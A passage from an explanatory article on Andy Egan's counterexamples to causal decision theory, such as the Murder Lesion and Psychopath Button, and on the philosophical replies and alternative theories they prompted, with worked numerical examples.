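# Andy Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory and their role in the debate over functional decision theory

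## What is Egan's argument against causal decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how people ought to choose, given what they believe and want. Decision theorists usually score each available act by a weighted average of how good its possible results would be, and count the act with the highest score as rational. Philosophers disagree about the weights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would give you the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed your credences (degrees of confidence, from 0 to 1) about what causes what. The two views agree about most everyday choices but differ in unusual ones such as Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already guessed your choice and set the prizes based on that guess.

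In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published several hypothetical choices in which CDT appears to recommend a foolish act. The best known are the Murder Lesion and the Psychopath Button. Some philosophers responded by defending CDT, and others developed theories that give the same verdicts as Egan on these cases. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, later used the cases to explain and test their own proposal, functional decision theory. Their arguments against CDT rely mainly on other examples.

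Egan is a professor at Rutgers University with a PhD from MIT. Egan works on the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of language and metaphysics, according to Rutgers University's *Andy Egan* profile, and "a bit of" decision theory, according to Egan's personal website. The counterexamples were published in *The Philosophical Review*, according to Rutgers University's *Selected Publications* page. A draft had circulated for about two years beforehand.

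### The Smoking Lesion

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) starts with the kind of example that turned many philosophers, Egan included, away from EDT. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people do, but only because a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan thinks it clear that she should smoke.

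To show how the two theories come apart here, Egan borrows a notion from the philosopher David Lewis. A dependency hypothesis is a complete claim about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do. You usually don't know which dependency hypothesis is true, so you spread your credence over several. Write *K* for a dependency hypothesis, *c* for your credence, and *v*(*K* & *A*) for how good things would be if *K* were true and you did *A*. The two scores for an act *A*, summing over every *K*, are then:

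EDT value of *A* = Σ *c*(*K* | *A*) × *v*(*K* & *A*)

CDT value of *A* = Σ *c*(*K*) × *v*(*K* & *A*)

The formulas differ only in the first factor. EDT uses your credence in each dependency hypothesis conditional on your doing *A*, so the weights can change from one act to the next, while CDT uses your unconditional credence, which is the same for every act.

Suppose, for illustration, that smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer is worth −100. The two relevant dependency hypotheses are that she will get cancer whatever she does and that she will escape it whatever she does. Her credence in getting cancer is 0.5 given that she smokes and 0.1 given that she doesn't. She thinks it 0.25 likely that she will smoke, so her overall credence in cancer is 0.2. Under EDT, smoking scores −49 and abstaining −10, so abstaining is better. Under CDT, smoking scores −19 and abstaining −20, so smoking is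 better. The difference of 1 is the pleasure of smoking, which is the only thing Susan's choice affects.

Abstaining would be good news for Susan, but it would not benefit her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry distinguishes auspicious acts from efficacious ones, and holds that a person should perform the efficacious act when the two conflict. Egan agrees, and repeats Lewis's complaint that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), whose author discussed the paper with Egan, gives an everyday example. If watching television is correlated with being an idiot but does not cause it, you may as well watch, because switching off the television will not make you any cleverer.

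### The Murder Lesion

CDT gets Susan's case right because it ignores what her choice would reveal about her. Egan then describes a choice in which that information matters.

Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. If she shoots and hits, things will go very well for her. If she shoots and misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life and resents them. If she doesn't shoot, her life will stay tolerable. Mary has practised at the range, her gun is reliable, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks that if she were to shoot, she would very likely hit. She also knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most people who shoot miss.

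Egan assigns a value of 10 to shooting and hitting, −10 to shooting and missing, and 0 to holding fire. The two relevant dependency hypotheses are again that Mary would hit if she shot and that she would miss if she shot. Egan does not give exact credences, only two constraints. Mary's unconditional credence that she would hit is above 0.5, because she has practiced so much. Her credence that she would hit, conditional on her shooting, is below 0.5, because shooting is strong evidence of the lesion. If Mary shoots, and would hit if she shot, then she does hit. So, conditional on her shooting, her credence that she would hit cannot exceed her credence that she does hit, which is below 0.5 because she knows that most shooters miss.

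It is easy to find numbers that fit. Let Mary's credence that she will shoot be 0.2. Let her credence that she would hit be 0.2 given that she shoots, and 0.825 given that she does not. Her unconditional credence that she would hit is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825, which is 0.7. The scores for shooting are:

CDT: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

EDT: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6

Holding fire scores 0 on both theories. So a follower of CDT shoots and a follower of EDT does not, and Egan's verdict is that shooting is irrational. (The 4 depends on how likely Mary thinks it is that she will shoot, a fact that matters a good deal to those who defend CDT by looking at how deliberation unfolds.)

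*Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, identifies what Egan changed. In Susan's case, a common cause produces an act and, separately, a bad outcome. In the altered case, the common cause produces the act and also makes it harmful. In the post's own example, a rare gene inclines people to smoke and makes them vulnerable to cancer if they do. People without the gene can smoke safely, and people with it can stay safe by not smoking. Smoking would therefore harm the people most likely to take it up, and a person who ignores what the choice reveals about their genes will miss this.

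The post suggests that the same alteration can turn most counterexamples to EDT into counterexamples to CDT, but it also notes that the match is imperfect. If the gene were common, Susan would already think it likely that smoking would harm her, and CDT would advise against it. The alteration works only if the person starts out confident that the act would go well and would lose that confidence if she learned she was going to perform it. Mary meets this condition because of her time at the range.

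One commenter on the post compared the problem to a distinction in epidemiology between the average effect of an exposure on people in general and its effect on those who expose themselves, compared with what would have happened to them otherwise. In Mary's case the first quantity corresponds to 4 and the second to −6. For Susan, in the original Smoking Lesion, both are 1, which is just the pleasure of smoking. The comparison shows that the trouble with shooting is causal. The worry is that, in someone who shoots, the shot itself will probably cause a disaster, not that shooting would be bad news about a lesion Mary already has.

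*Problems for Decision Theories* points out that all of these examples work only for people who can't detect all of their own mental states by introspection. If Mary could detect whatever beliefs, desires or impulses the lesion works through, she would have the evidence about her aim before choosing, and her choice would add nothing to it. CDT and EDT would then agree. The post argues that the examples still count, because a general theory of rational choice should cover people with imperfect access to their own minds. That seems a fair demand. But in Egan's cases the act has to provide evidence beyond what the person already knows about herself, so readers who picture the lesion as a felt urge to shoot are picturing a different problem.

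### The Psychopath Button

Some people to whom Egan described Mary's choice did not share the intuition that shooting would be irrational. More people share the corresponding intuition about Egan's second case, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested. Paul is debating whether to press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks it would be much better to live in a world without them. But he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he very strongly prefers living in a world with psychopaths to dying.

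Egan reports that "pretty much everyone" has the intuition that Paul should not press the button, though he is describing informal reactions, not survey results. He thinks both Paul's case and Mary's succeed and says that either would be enough, so a reader who thinks Mary should shoot still has to answer Paul's case.

Egan gives no figures for Paul's case and says only that the analysis resembles Mary's. Suppose that Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10 if he survives, dying at −100, and not pressing the button at 0. Paul thinks he is unlikely to press. Suppose also that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 unconditionally and 0.9 given that he presses. Pressing then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, under CDT and 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100, or −89, under EDT. With these values, CDT favours pressing only if Paul's unconditional credence that he is a psychopath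 is below one in eleven. The worse Paul considers death, the more confident he must be at the start that he is not a psychopath for the example to work. The story does not specify how confident he is, and most readers presumably supply their own assumption.

Egan draws from the two cases the general principle that, when you have two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. A footnote adds that this depends on the payoffs, because a small chance of a very good result can outweigh a probable bad one. If killing Alfred were worth 50 to Mary instead of 10, then even with only a 0.2 chance of hitting, shooting would score 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she might reasonably fire while expecting to miss. With the payoffs Egan gives, no outcome is good enough to justify that risk.

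The charge against CDT has the same two parts as the older charge against EDT. CDT endorses particular irrational acts, shooting and pressing, and it endorses an irrational policy of doing what you confidently expect to make things worse. A correct theory of rational choice would do neither. Much depends on *when* the person has the expectation. Before she decides, Mary is confident, with credence 0.7, that shooting would turn out well. She expects it to turn out badly only on the supposition that she shoots. Egan's principle counts against CDT if the relevant expectation is the one a person would have in performing the act. A defender of CDT can reply that Mary should use her current credences, so the argument relies more on intuitions about Paul than on the principle. It is hard to picture him pressing the button, realising what this implies about him, and still thinking that he chose well.

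### Doomed plans

Two further groups of examples replace the lesion with knowledge of how things will turn out. Suppose that you own a time machine and are convinced that there is a single, unbranching timeline. You want to save a document that everyone believes perished when the library of Alexandria burned. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to stop the fire. You have skilled accomplices, excellent equipment and all the time you need to prepare. If you have no firm opinion about which plan you will pursue, you are likely to be confident that you *would* succeed if you were to try to stop the fire. But you know that the fire took place, so you also know that any attempt you actually make will fail. It would be silly to try. CDT can nonetheless favour trying, because it evaluates the plan using your unconditional confidence in your own competence and doesn't take into account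 your knowledge that every actual attempt fails.

Egan also gives a financial version. If you go back in time to set up an investment that will pay a large sum into your bank account, you should schedule the payment for a date after you last checked your balance and saw no such deposit.

The oracle cases have the same structure. An infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. You should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes to limit the harm. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs to avoid the bite would be a waste of effort. Egan adds that neither kind of case requires certainty. The more reliable you take the oracle or your historical information to be, the worse an idea it is to try to prevent what is predicted.

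These examples are stark, but they are probably less persuasive than Paul's button to anyone who has doubts about time travel or prophecy. Egan includes them partly to clarify what goes wrong in the other cases, and they do this well. Each features a plan that looks excellent in the abstract but hopeless once you suppose that you will adopt it.

### Ratifiability

That description suggests that CDT may need only an extra rule against plans that look bad once you have settled on them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already introduced the concept of a ratifiable act, which is one that still looks at least as good as its alternatives once you suppose that you have decided on it. In the published paper, Egan tests a version of CDT in which you choose an act only if it is ratifiable and, if several are, choose the one with the highest CDT value.

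The requirement rules out shooting. If Mary supposes that she has decided to shoot, her credence that she would hit drops to 0.2, shooting scores −6, and holding fire looks better. But the requirement also rules out holding fire. If she supposes that she has decided against shooting, her credence that she would hit rises to 0.825, shooting scores 6.5, and shooting looks better. Paul is in the same position, since deciding not to press the button reassures him that he is sane and so could press it safely. Neither of them has a ratifiable option, so the amended theory yields no recommendation. Egan finds this inadequate because he thinks refraining is the rational choice in both cases and a correct theory should yield that result.

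Egan next considers lexical ratificationism, which ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one and ranks acts within each group by their EDT values. This gives the answers Egan wants in the cases so far. Susan should smoke, because smoking is her only ratifiable option. Whichever way she supposes she has decided, smoking comes out ahead by 1. Mary and Paul have no ratifiable options, so the view ranks their acts by EDT value alone, and they should refrain.

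A three-option case from Anil Gupta persuaded Egan to give up this view as well. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes, or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would be better off with cigarettes and cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, but both would be much worse off smoking nothing. Non-smokers are best off as they are. The figures below are invented to fit this description.

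| If you decide on | Value of cigars | Value of cigarettes | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 5 | 10 | −50 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 5 | −50 |
| Not smoking | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, because the bottom row is the only one where the act you have decided on has the highest value. Lexical ratificationism therefore recommends it. Yet someone torn between cigars and cigarettes seems to know for sure that giving up both would be a mistake. Egan concludes that the case refutes every form of ratificationism, not just the lexical kind, but later ratificationists dispute this.

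*Problems for Decision Theories* disputes the example. The evidence about your lesions has to lie in your final decision, because if it lay in a mere inclination towards cigars, you could notice the inclination and switch to cigarettes at no risk. So if the ratificationist's advice persuades you to smoke nothing, that decision is strong evidence that you belong in the bottom row, where smoking nothing is best, and the advice is therefore good for anyone who takes it.

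Egan replied, according to the post, that this might do for guiding your own choices, but that a decision theory should also tell us when *other people's* choices deserve criticism. If a man has settled on cigars, it would be bizarre to tell him that he ought to have smoked nothing, when he probably has a condition that would have made abstaining very bad for him. The blogger accepted the consequence and held that nobody can advise another person in such a case before seeing what that person decides. This is a serious drawback, since philosophers use these cases mostly to judge other people's choices. Still, the exchange weakens Gupta's case as an objection to ratificationism taken purely as first-person advice.

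Egan does not return to EDT, which still gives what Egan regards as the wrong answer about Susan. A later paper, *Egan and Agents*, describes the result as a dilemma, with counterexamples to both main theories, and looks for a way out by revising EDT. Egan, when introducing the counterexamples, calls the problems for CDT fatal but offers no replacement: "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place."

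## Can causal decision theory be defended against the cases?

Neither of Mary's options is ratifiable. Merely leaning towards one act gives her evidence that the other would be better, a condition philosophers call decision instability. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that CDT has faced unstable cases from the beginning. The 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper that introduced the theory included one, about a man trying to avoid an appointment with Death.

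The main defence of CDT starts from this instability. It holds that Mary should update on the evidence from her own deliberation before she uses CDT to choose. On this view, Egan derives CDT's verdict too early, before Mary has finished updating.

### Deliberating to equilibrium

The philosopher James Joyce worked out the defence in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), using a numerical version of the Murder Lesion. Twenty per cent of people in Mary's position have the lesion. Of these, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and all who shoot hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing −30 and holding fire 0. Mary's credence that she has the lesion starts at 0.2, so the expected value of shooting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and CDT favours it over holding fire.

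The same figures imply that Mary's credence that she will shoot is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.24. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.16/0.24, or 2/3, given that she shoots, and 0.04/0.76, or 1/19, given that she doesn't. Thinking about her choice gives her a reason to revise the 0.24, but not these two conditional credences. If she knows that she follows CDT and sees that shooting currently has the higher score, she should become more confident that she will shoot. If *p* is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion is 2/3 × *p* + 1/19 × (1 − *p*), which rises with *p*.

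| Credence that she will shoot | Credence that she has the lesion | CDT value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | −4.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −16.7 |

The two options tie when her credence in the lesion is 0.25, which happens when *p* is 9/28, or about 0.32. Below that point shooting looks better and *p* goes up, while above it holding fire looks better and *p* goes down. At 9/28 she has no reason to change *p*, so she is in a deliberational equilibrium, a state in which further reflection on the options doesn't change your credence about your own choice.

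Joyce took this model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms. In it, you raise your credence in an act only if the act scores better than your present prospects, which are the average of the acts' scores weighted by your credence in performing each. Mary's prospects at the start are 0.24 × 2, or 0.48. Shooting scores higher than that and holding fire does not, so *p* rises, but it need not jump to 1. If she adjusts in large steps, she may overshoot and swing back and forth for a while. As Armendt notes, continuous adjustment avoids the swings in simple cases, and stepwise adjustment can also settle if the steps shrink over time.

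Joyce makes Mary go through all this because he thinks you should take in any relevant information you can get without giving anything up before you choose, and Mary can get information about her own leanings in this way. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, describes the same requirement as one of consistency. Mary believes that she will do whatever scores best, and she can see that shooting scores best, yet she thinks it only 0.24 likely that she will shoot. Those beliefs are inconsistent, and in an unstable case an agent's beliefs of this kind are consistent only where the options tie.

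### What the equilibrium settles

Joyce concludes that Mary may either shoot or not, because at equilibrium both acts have the highest score. She will regret whichever act she settles on, since it will give her evidence that the other would have been better, but Joyce denies that this makes the act irrational. Her credence of 0.32 is a belief about what she will do, and she has no duty to arrange a 32% chance of shooting.

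In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) also ends deliberation at an equilibrium, but for a different reason. He holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision, a rule he names after Édith Piaf. His example is a version of Paul's button in which a man called Johnny has a credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath, rising to 0.9 if he pushes and falling to 0 if he doesn't. Pushing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pushing is worth 0. The expected value of pushing is therefore 8.9 at the start and −89 once Johnny is sure he will push. Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pushing is foolish. He objects that a follower of CDT will regret either decision as soon as he has made it.

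Arntzenius proposes that decision theory evaluate a person's credences about his own acts instead of the acts themselves. Rational credences must be in equilibrium, and the theory does not further specify which act is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least", but he prefers it to the usual idea of a mixed decision, in which you perform each act with a chosen probability. People rarely have a randomising device to hand, and giving them one would change the problem. He gives Johnny's equilibrium as a credence of 10/110 in pushing and 9/110 in being a psychopath. These figures seem to be a slip, though one that doesn't affect the argument. Pushing is still worth 1 at those credences, and the options tie when the credences are 10/99 and 1/11 respectively.

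Joyce, then, evaluates acts at the equilibrium and finds both permissible, so Johnny may push. Arntzenius recommends the equilibrium itself, so his account doesn't settle whether Johnny may push.

Plommer argues that mixed decisions don't escape regret in any case. Suppose you and a friend bet on whether an unseen pet, Tim, is a cat or a dog. A bet on either is fair. But your friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tim's brother Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You would then be certain to lose, because the brothers belong to the same species. The value of the combined bet isn't the average of the values of the two simple bets, because Tom's species determines which bet you make and also reveals which bet will lose.

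Paul's mixed decision has the same defect. In Plommer's figures, Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he pushes and 0.05 if he doesn't, and the two acts tie when his credence in pushing is 1/22. Averaging their scores gives the mixture a value of 0. But if Paul pushes as a result of the mixture, he is still probably a psychopath. His credence is 19/440 that he will push and die, and only 1/440 that he will push and live, so the mixture is worth about −4.3. Either plain act, at 0, looks better. The mixture is therefore not ratifiable, and Plommer proves that no mixture is, in any two-option case of this kind where the evidence comes from the act itself. (If a predictor could foresee only the probabilities that you chose, and not the act that resulted, a mixture could be ratifiable.)

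The natural objection is that Paul could toss a coin, and a coin toss reveals nothing about his mental health. Plommer replies that this would be a different case, because Egan stipulates that pushing *is* evidence of psychopathy. This seems right, and it means that Arntzenius can keep his official view about credences but can't promise a life free from regret. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's account of what Paul should believe, but raises a problem for it without offering a solution. If Paul picks pushing and sees his hand move towards the button, his credence that he will push rises above 1/22, so he now prefers to stop. To finish the act, he must either stay at equilibrium until it is too late to turn back, which is psychologically implausible, or go on with what he now thinks is a mistake.

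### The Simple Response

Armendt thinks that CDT needs no rule about equilibrium to answer Egan. Egan describes CDT as holding fixed a person's *initial* views about what causes what, but Armendt replies that it has always used *current* views. CDT rightly recommends shooting while Mary thinks she is probably healthy, and it recommends holding fire once she expects to miss. According to Armendt, Egan judges the earlier recommendation by Mary's later beliefs. Armendt calls this reply the Simple Response.

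If Armendt's response is correct, CDT doesn't have the irrational policy that Egan attributes to it. It never recommends an act that Mary, by her credences at that moment, expects to turn out worse. The response also covers people who have to act before their deliberation reaches equilibrium. Joyce and Arntzenius both treat equilibrium as the one proper standpoint for choosing, but deliberation takes time and effort, and most people can't work out a figure like 9/28 in the middle of a decision. Armendt allows Mary to stop at any point and do what then scores best. If she recognises the kind of problem she is in and sees that deliberation would end in a tie, she can skip it and just pick.

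Armendt also explains Egan's intuition by suggesting that people who hear the story stop deliberating after one step, from "shooting looks good" to "but then I probably have the lesion". One more step would bring them to "but if I'm not going to shoot, my aim is probably fine", and shooting would look good again. Armendt sees no reason to stop after the first step.

This explains why shooting seems foolish, but it explains less well why the impression lasts. People told that Paul has firmly decided not to press, and is therefore almost certainly sane, may well agree that he could press safely, but few would conclude that he now ought to. If the intuition came only from stopping the reasoning early, it should weaken when people continue, yet readers who have followed the whole cycle often still think that Paul should not press the button.

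### Which credences should Mary use?

Egan's supporters can also reply that a person who knows what she will believe after acting should use those beliefs now, since they will rest on more evidence. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, examines this argument and shows that it has a cost. For Mary, the argument means using her credence that she would hit if she shot, *given that she does shoot*. Write S for shooting, H for hitting and S → H for "if Mary were to shoot, she would hit". Among the possibilities in which Mary does shoot, S → H is true in exactly those in which she hits. So:

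*c*(S → H | S) = *c*((S → H) & S) / *c*(S) = *c*(H & S) / *c*(S) = *c*(H | S)

The last term is the weight that EDT uses. Anyone who scores every act in Egan's way will therefore agree with EDT in every case, including Susan's, where EDT implies that she shouldn't smoke. Fusco derives the same result for David Lewis's version, which uses the *chance* of hitting that shooting would bring about instead of treating "she would hit" as simply true or false. Lewis preferred chances because it seems wrong to insist that an untossed fair coin would definitely land heads or definitely land tails.

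A follower of CDT can take this as a rebuttal, since the appeal to Mary's future credences is the evidential reasoning that CDT rejects in Newcomb's problem. Fusco doesn't think that settles the matter, because it is still hard to see what is wrong with planning to use better-informed beliefs. She suggests challenging an assumption behind the argument, the rule of conditionalization, which says that when you learn something, your new credences should equal your old ones conditional on it. The rule fails for some sentences. If your credence in rain is zero and you learn that it *might* rain, your credence should rise above zero, but conditionalizing leaves it at zero. Fusco proposes that claims about the chances an act would produce also need their own rule. Under her rule, when you perform the act, you should set your credence in each outcome to the chance you expected the act to give it.

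In Joyce's version of the case, Mary would then pull the trigger with a credence of 0.8 that she will hit, even though she knows that two thirds of shooters miss. That is a lot to accept to save CDT. Fusco presents the proposal as a start and concedes that Egan's underlying argument is hard to counter.

A related charge is that Egan and CDT evaluate inconsistent descriptions of the case. CDT evaluates shooting for someone who is probably healthy, whereas Egan condemns it for someone whose shooting shows that she probably isn't. If so, Egan's verdict can't refute CDT's. Even then, Mary has trouble forming a stable intention to shoot, because the intention is evidence that her aim is bad. One way to keep the intention is to update by imaging, which means supposing that you bring something about and changing only the beliefs that bear on its effects. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal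 Decision Theorist*, uses a Rolex to illustrate how this differs from ordinary updating on evidence. Owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. If Mary images on her decision to shoot, her credence that she has the lesion doesn't change, because shooting doesn't cause lesions. This helps her carry out what CDT first recommended, but only by setting aside evidence that most people would want her to use.

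*Absolution* is mainly a reply to another critic, Adam Elga, and is only indirectly linked to Egan. Elga describes two choices about whether to raise your hand. In the first, raising your hand is a bet that a well-supported set of deterministic laws is true. The second is a Newcomb problem in which the large prize depends on whether the distant past, under those laws, would lead you to raise your hand. Most followers of CDT want to raise their hand in the first and not in the second. Elga proves, on certain assumptions, that no single set of credences supports both choices.

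Fusco answers that a single person can still make both choices, because deliberating about different prizes changes her credences in different ways. Suppose you are 0.75 confident that you will stay in Hoboken tonight rather than take the free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw you there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw you there. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so you become surer that you will stay. In a second problem, you start with the same credences, but the predictor has paid $20 into your bank account if she foresaw you staying, and $5 awaits you in Secaucus regardless. Going is better by $5 whatever she foresaw, so you become surer that you will go. Mary's case also depends on what Fusco calls decision dependence, in which an act's CDT score varies with your credence that you will perform it. But Fusco cites Egan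 only as one of several writers on unstable cases and doesn't defend a verdict on Mary or Paul.

### The permission to press

Egan's intuition was that Mary must not shoot and Paul must not press. Even if the equilibrium defence works, it shows only that they may refrain, and it still allows them to shoot and press. This is unlikely to satisfy someone who finds it absurd for Paul to press.

Joyce answers that the intuition is unreliable. Armendt reports that Joyce suspects it comes from the story's framing and from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Joyce also rejects the appeal to regret, arguing that Mary will have cause for regret whatever she does. Armendt agrees about regret but doubts that framing and loss aversion explain the intuition, because Egan stresses what Mary comes to expect, not how much she dreads it.

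The point about regret is weaker than it looks because the regrets differ in size. In Joyce's figures, if Mary is sure she will shoot, she thinks she would do 16.7 better by holding fire, but if she is sure she will hold fire, she thinks she would do only 7.9 better by shooting. The figures for Arntzenius's Johnny are 89 and 10. Joyce can insist that only the scores at equilibrium count, but someone who prefers to make the smaller mistake doesn't seem confused.

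MacAskill (2016) offers a more sympathetic explanation in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*. He proposes that people are reasonably unsure which decision theory is true and allow for that when they choose. Suppose, as before, that CDT initially favours pressing by 4.5 and EDT favours refraining by 89. If the two sets of scores are comparable, a credence of about 0.05 in EDT is enough for Paul to refrain. MacAskill argues that this explains why intuitions differ between the Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button, and that it supports the causal approach. But the explanation depends on the stakes. If cancer is worth −100 to Susan and smoking only 1, allowing for uncertainty in the same way would stop her from smoking unless she was almost certain of CDT.

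An agent who has no doubts about CDT might still reach Egan's verdict if he is averse to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses a version of CDT that Lara Buchak developed for people who dislike risk. It values an act at its worst outcome plus the gain from a better one, multiplied by a reduced version of the better outcome's probability. One of Solomon's examples reduces each probability by squaring it. If Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, pressing then scores −100 + 110 × 0.95², or about −0.7, and he should refrain. In Plommer's version of the case he should also keep refraining, because his credence stays at 0.05 even when he is sure that he won't press. Refraining is then ratifiable, and this version of CDT gives Egan's verdict without evidential weights.

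Solomon is neutral on whether such caution is rational. A follower of CDT who thinks it isn't can dismiss the intuition about Paul along with other risk-averse intuitions. But caution can't stabilise every case. If Mary has Egan's payoffs of 10 and −10 and a credence of 0.7 that she would hit, the squared weights lower the value of shooting to −0.2. If deciding not to shoot then raises her credence to 0.825, the value goes back up to 3.6. Johnny, who becomes certain of his sanity by not pushing, faces the same problem. Solomon favours the deliberative approach for such cases but still counts pure decision instability as an open problem for CDT.

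## What theories have been built to respect Egan's verdicts?

Most of the defences above keep CDT's formula, or something close to it, and dispute how to apply it. Other philosophers accept Egan's verdicts about Mary and Paul and have looked for a new formula. They reject EDT because they think it gets Newcomb's problem wrong.

### Newcomb's problem

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969, there is a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is almost never wrong has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and nothing if she expected you to two-box.

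EDT recommends one-boxing, because one-boxers can expect about $1,000,000 and two-boxers about $1,000. CDT recommends two-boxing, because the million is either there or not, and in both cases taking the second box adds $1,000. An act *dominates* another if it does better under every dependency hypothesis, as two-boxing does here. The predictor doesn't need to be very good for the theories to disagree. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes a case where the predictor is right only 51% of the time and the sure prize is $10,000. EDT still recommends leaving the sure prize, because the expected value of leaving it is $510,000 and the expected value of taking it is $500,000.

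Most decision theorists have come to favour two-boxing, as Podgorski notes in *Tournament Decision Theory*, so the aim is a theory that recommends two-boxing and also recommends that Mary not shoot and Paul not press the button. Lexical ratificationism gives all three verdicts, but Egan gave it up because of Gupta's case about cigars and cigarettes.

### Wedgwood's benchmark

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, starts from Gandalf's remark in *The Lord of the Rings* that we don't choose the times we live in, only how to act in them. Some dependency hypotheses are much better for you than others, but you can't affect which one is true. Wedgwood infers that only the differences between your options *within* each hypothesis should count. One-boxers go wrong by comparing $1,000,000 under one hypothesis with $1,000 under another.

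CDT already ignores such comparisons. Wedgwood thinks its mistake is in its weights, which should be credences conditional on the act, as in EDT. He argues by analogy with belief. Your evidence might make it almost certain that it is raining and that you don't believe it is raining. You still shouldn't believe this conjunction, because believing it would make it false. The relevant probability is the claim's probability on the supposition that you believe it, and Wedgwood holds that the probabilities relevant to a choice are likewise conditional on making it.

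The resulting theory measures each act against a benchmark, *b*(*K*), for each dependency hypothesis *K*. With two options, the benchmark is the average of their values under that hypothesis. The score of an act *A*, summing over every *K*, is:

Benchmark score of *A* = Σ *c*(*K* | *A*) × (*v*(*K* & *A*) − *b*(*K*))

In Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion, the figures are as follows.

| | Mary has the lesion | Mary doesn't have it |
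|---|---|---|
| Value of shooting | −30 | 10 |
| Value of holding fire | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark | −15 | 5 |
| Shooting minus benchmark | −15 | 5 |
| Holding fire minus benchmark | 15 | −5 |

Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 2/3 if she shoots and 1/19 if she doesn't. Her scores are:

Shooting: 2/3 × (−15) + 1/3 × 5 = −8.3

Holding fire: 1/19 × 15 + 18/19 × (−5) = −3.9

The theory recommends holding fire. In Newcomb's problem it recommends two-boxing whatever the weights, because two-boxing is $500 above the benchmark and one-boxing is $500 below it whether or not the million is there. It also agrees with CDT whenever your choice gives you no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true.

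The verdict on Mary depends on where the benchmark is set. If it were the best available value under each hypothesis, shooting would score −20 and holding fire −9.5, so Mary should hold fire. If it were the worst, shooting would score 3.3 and holding fire 1.6, so she should shoot. Wedgwood uses the average and rejects both extremes, because a benchmark at the best value gives an act no credit for how far it beats its rivals, and one at the worst gives it no penalty for how far it falls short. Podgorski says that the benchmark's position hardly matters with two options, but in Mary's case it changes which act the theory recommends.

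Even with the average, some of the theory's verdicts in two-option cases are hard to accept. In one of Wedgwood's examples, a predictor has filled two boxes. If she expected you to take the left box, she put $100 in it and $120 in the right. If she expected you to take the right box, she put $500 in it and $1,000 in the left. People who take the left box therefore get $100, and people who take the right box get $500. The theory recommends the left box, because taking it means missing out on only $20 instead of $500. Wedgwood finds this acceptable but reports that many philosophers he asked did not.

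### Adding an option

With three or more options, the obvious benchmark is the average of them all. But then an option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose Mary could also swallow a pill that does nothing to people without the lesion but is worth −60 to anyone with it. The benchmark falls to −30 if she has the lesion and to 3.3 if she doesn't. Shooting then scores 2.2 and not shooting scores −1.6, so just having the dangerous pill available would give Mary a reason to shoot Alfred.

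Wedgwood recognises the problem and suggests ignoring options that you are virtually certain never to choose, along with any that another option dominates. Shooting dominates the pill, so Mary should ignore the pill, and not shooting is again the right choice.

Podgorski considers this ad hoc, since EDT would also get Newcomb's problem right if it could discard dominated options first. Following an argument by R. A. Briggs, he adds that a tiny change to the payoffs can bring a discarded option back. In his example, a variant of the story about avoiding Death, you can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus or Babylon, and Death is very good at predicting your choice.

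| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

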